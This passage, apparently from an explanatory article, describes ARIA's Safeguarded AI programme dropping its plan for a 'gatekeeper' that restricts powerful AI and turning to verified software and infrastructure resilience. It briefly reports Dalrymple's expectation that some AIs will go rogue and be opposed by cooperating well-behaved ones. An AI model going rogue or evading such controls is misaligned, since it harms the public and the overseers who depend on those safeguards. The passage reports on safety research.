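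The programme then dropped a planned round of funding for physical systems such as power grids and turned mainly to cybersecurity. According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*, the programme's web page, this was because the earlier plan had relied on the possibility that companies would not make the most dangerous AI openly available, and ARIA now regards that hypothesis as false. A safer way of using AI reduces the risk much less if anyone can also use the unsafe way.

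Ammann took over as director, and the new May 2026 thesis describes timely international agreement on a gatekeeper as less likely. The programme now aims to make society more resilient, and RAND also expects resilience to become more important as AI risk grows. ARIA invited some teams to build and verify critical software and others to attack it. Dalrymple's leading idea for a demonstration was a verified firewall for the internet connections that power grids, water systems and air traffic control now depend on.

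ARIA never tested a gatekeeper on a powerful AI, so this change isn't evidence that one would fail technically. It does show that the people with the most invested in the idea stopped counting on the world to adopt it. ARIA once wanted to show that people could use powerful models safely by restricting them, but its new tools are for large groups of AI agents that write software and prove it correct.

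In 2022 Dalrymple expected his approach to take five to ten years, which some colleagues thought absurdly fast. He now says it would have to be ready already to prevent the deployment of an extremely dangerous AI. He expects some AIs to go rogue and hopes that a larger number of well-behaved ones will cooperate against them, using proofs to show one another that their software is safe. This would require many powerful AIs to be trustworthy already, and a proof about the software they write can't show that they are.
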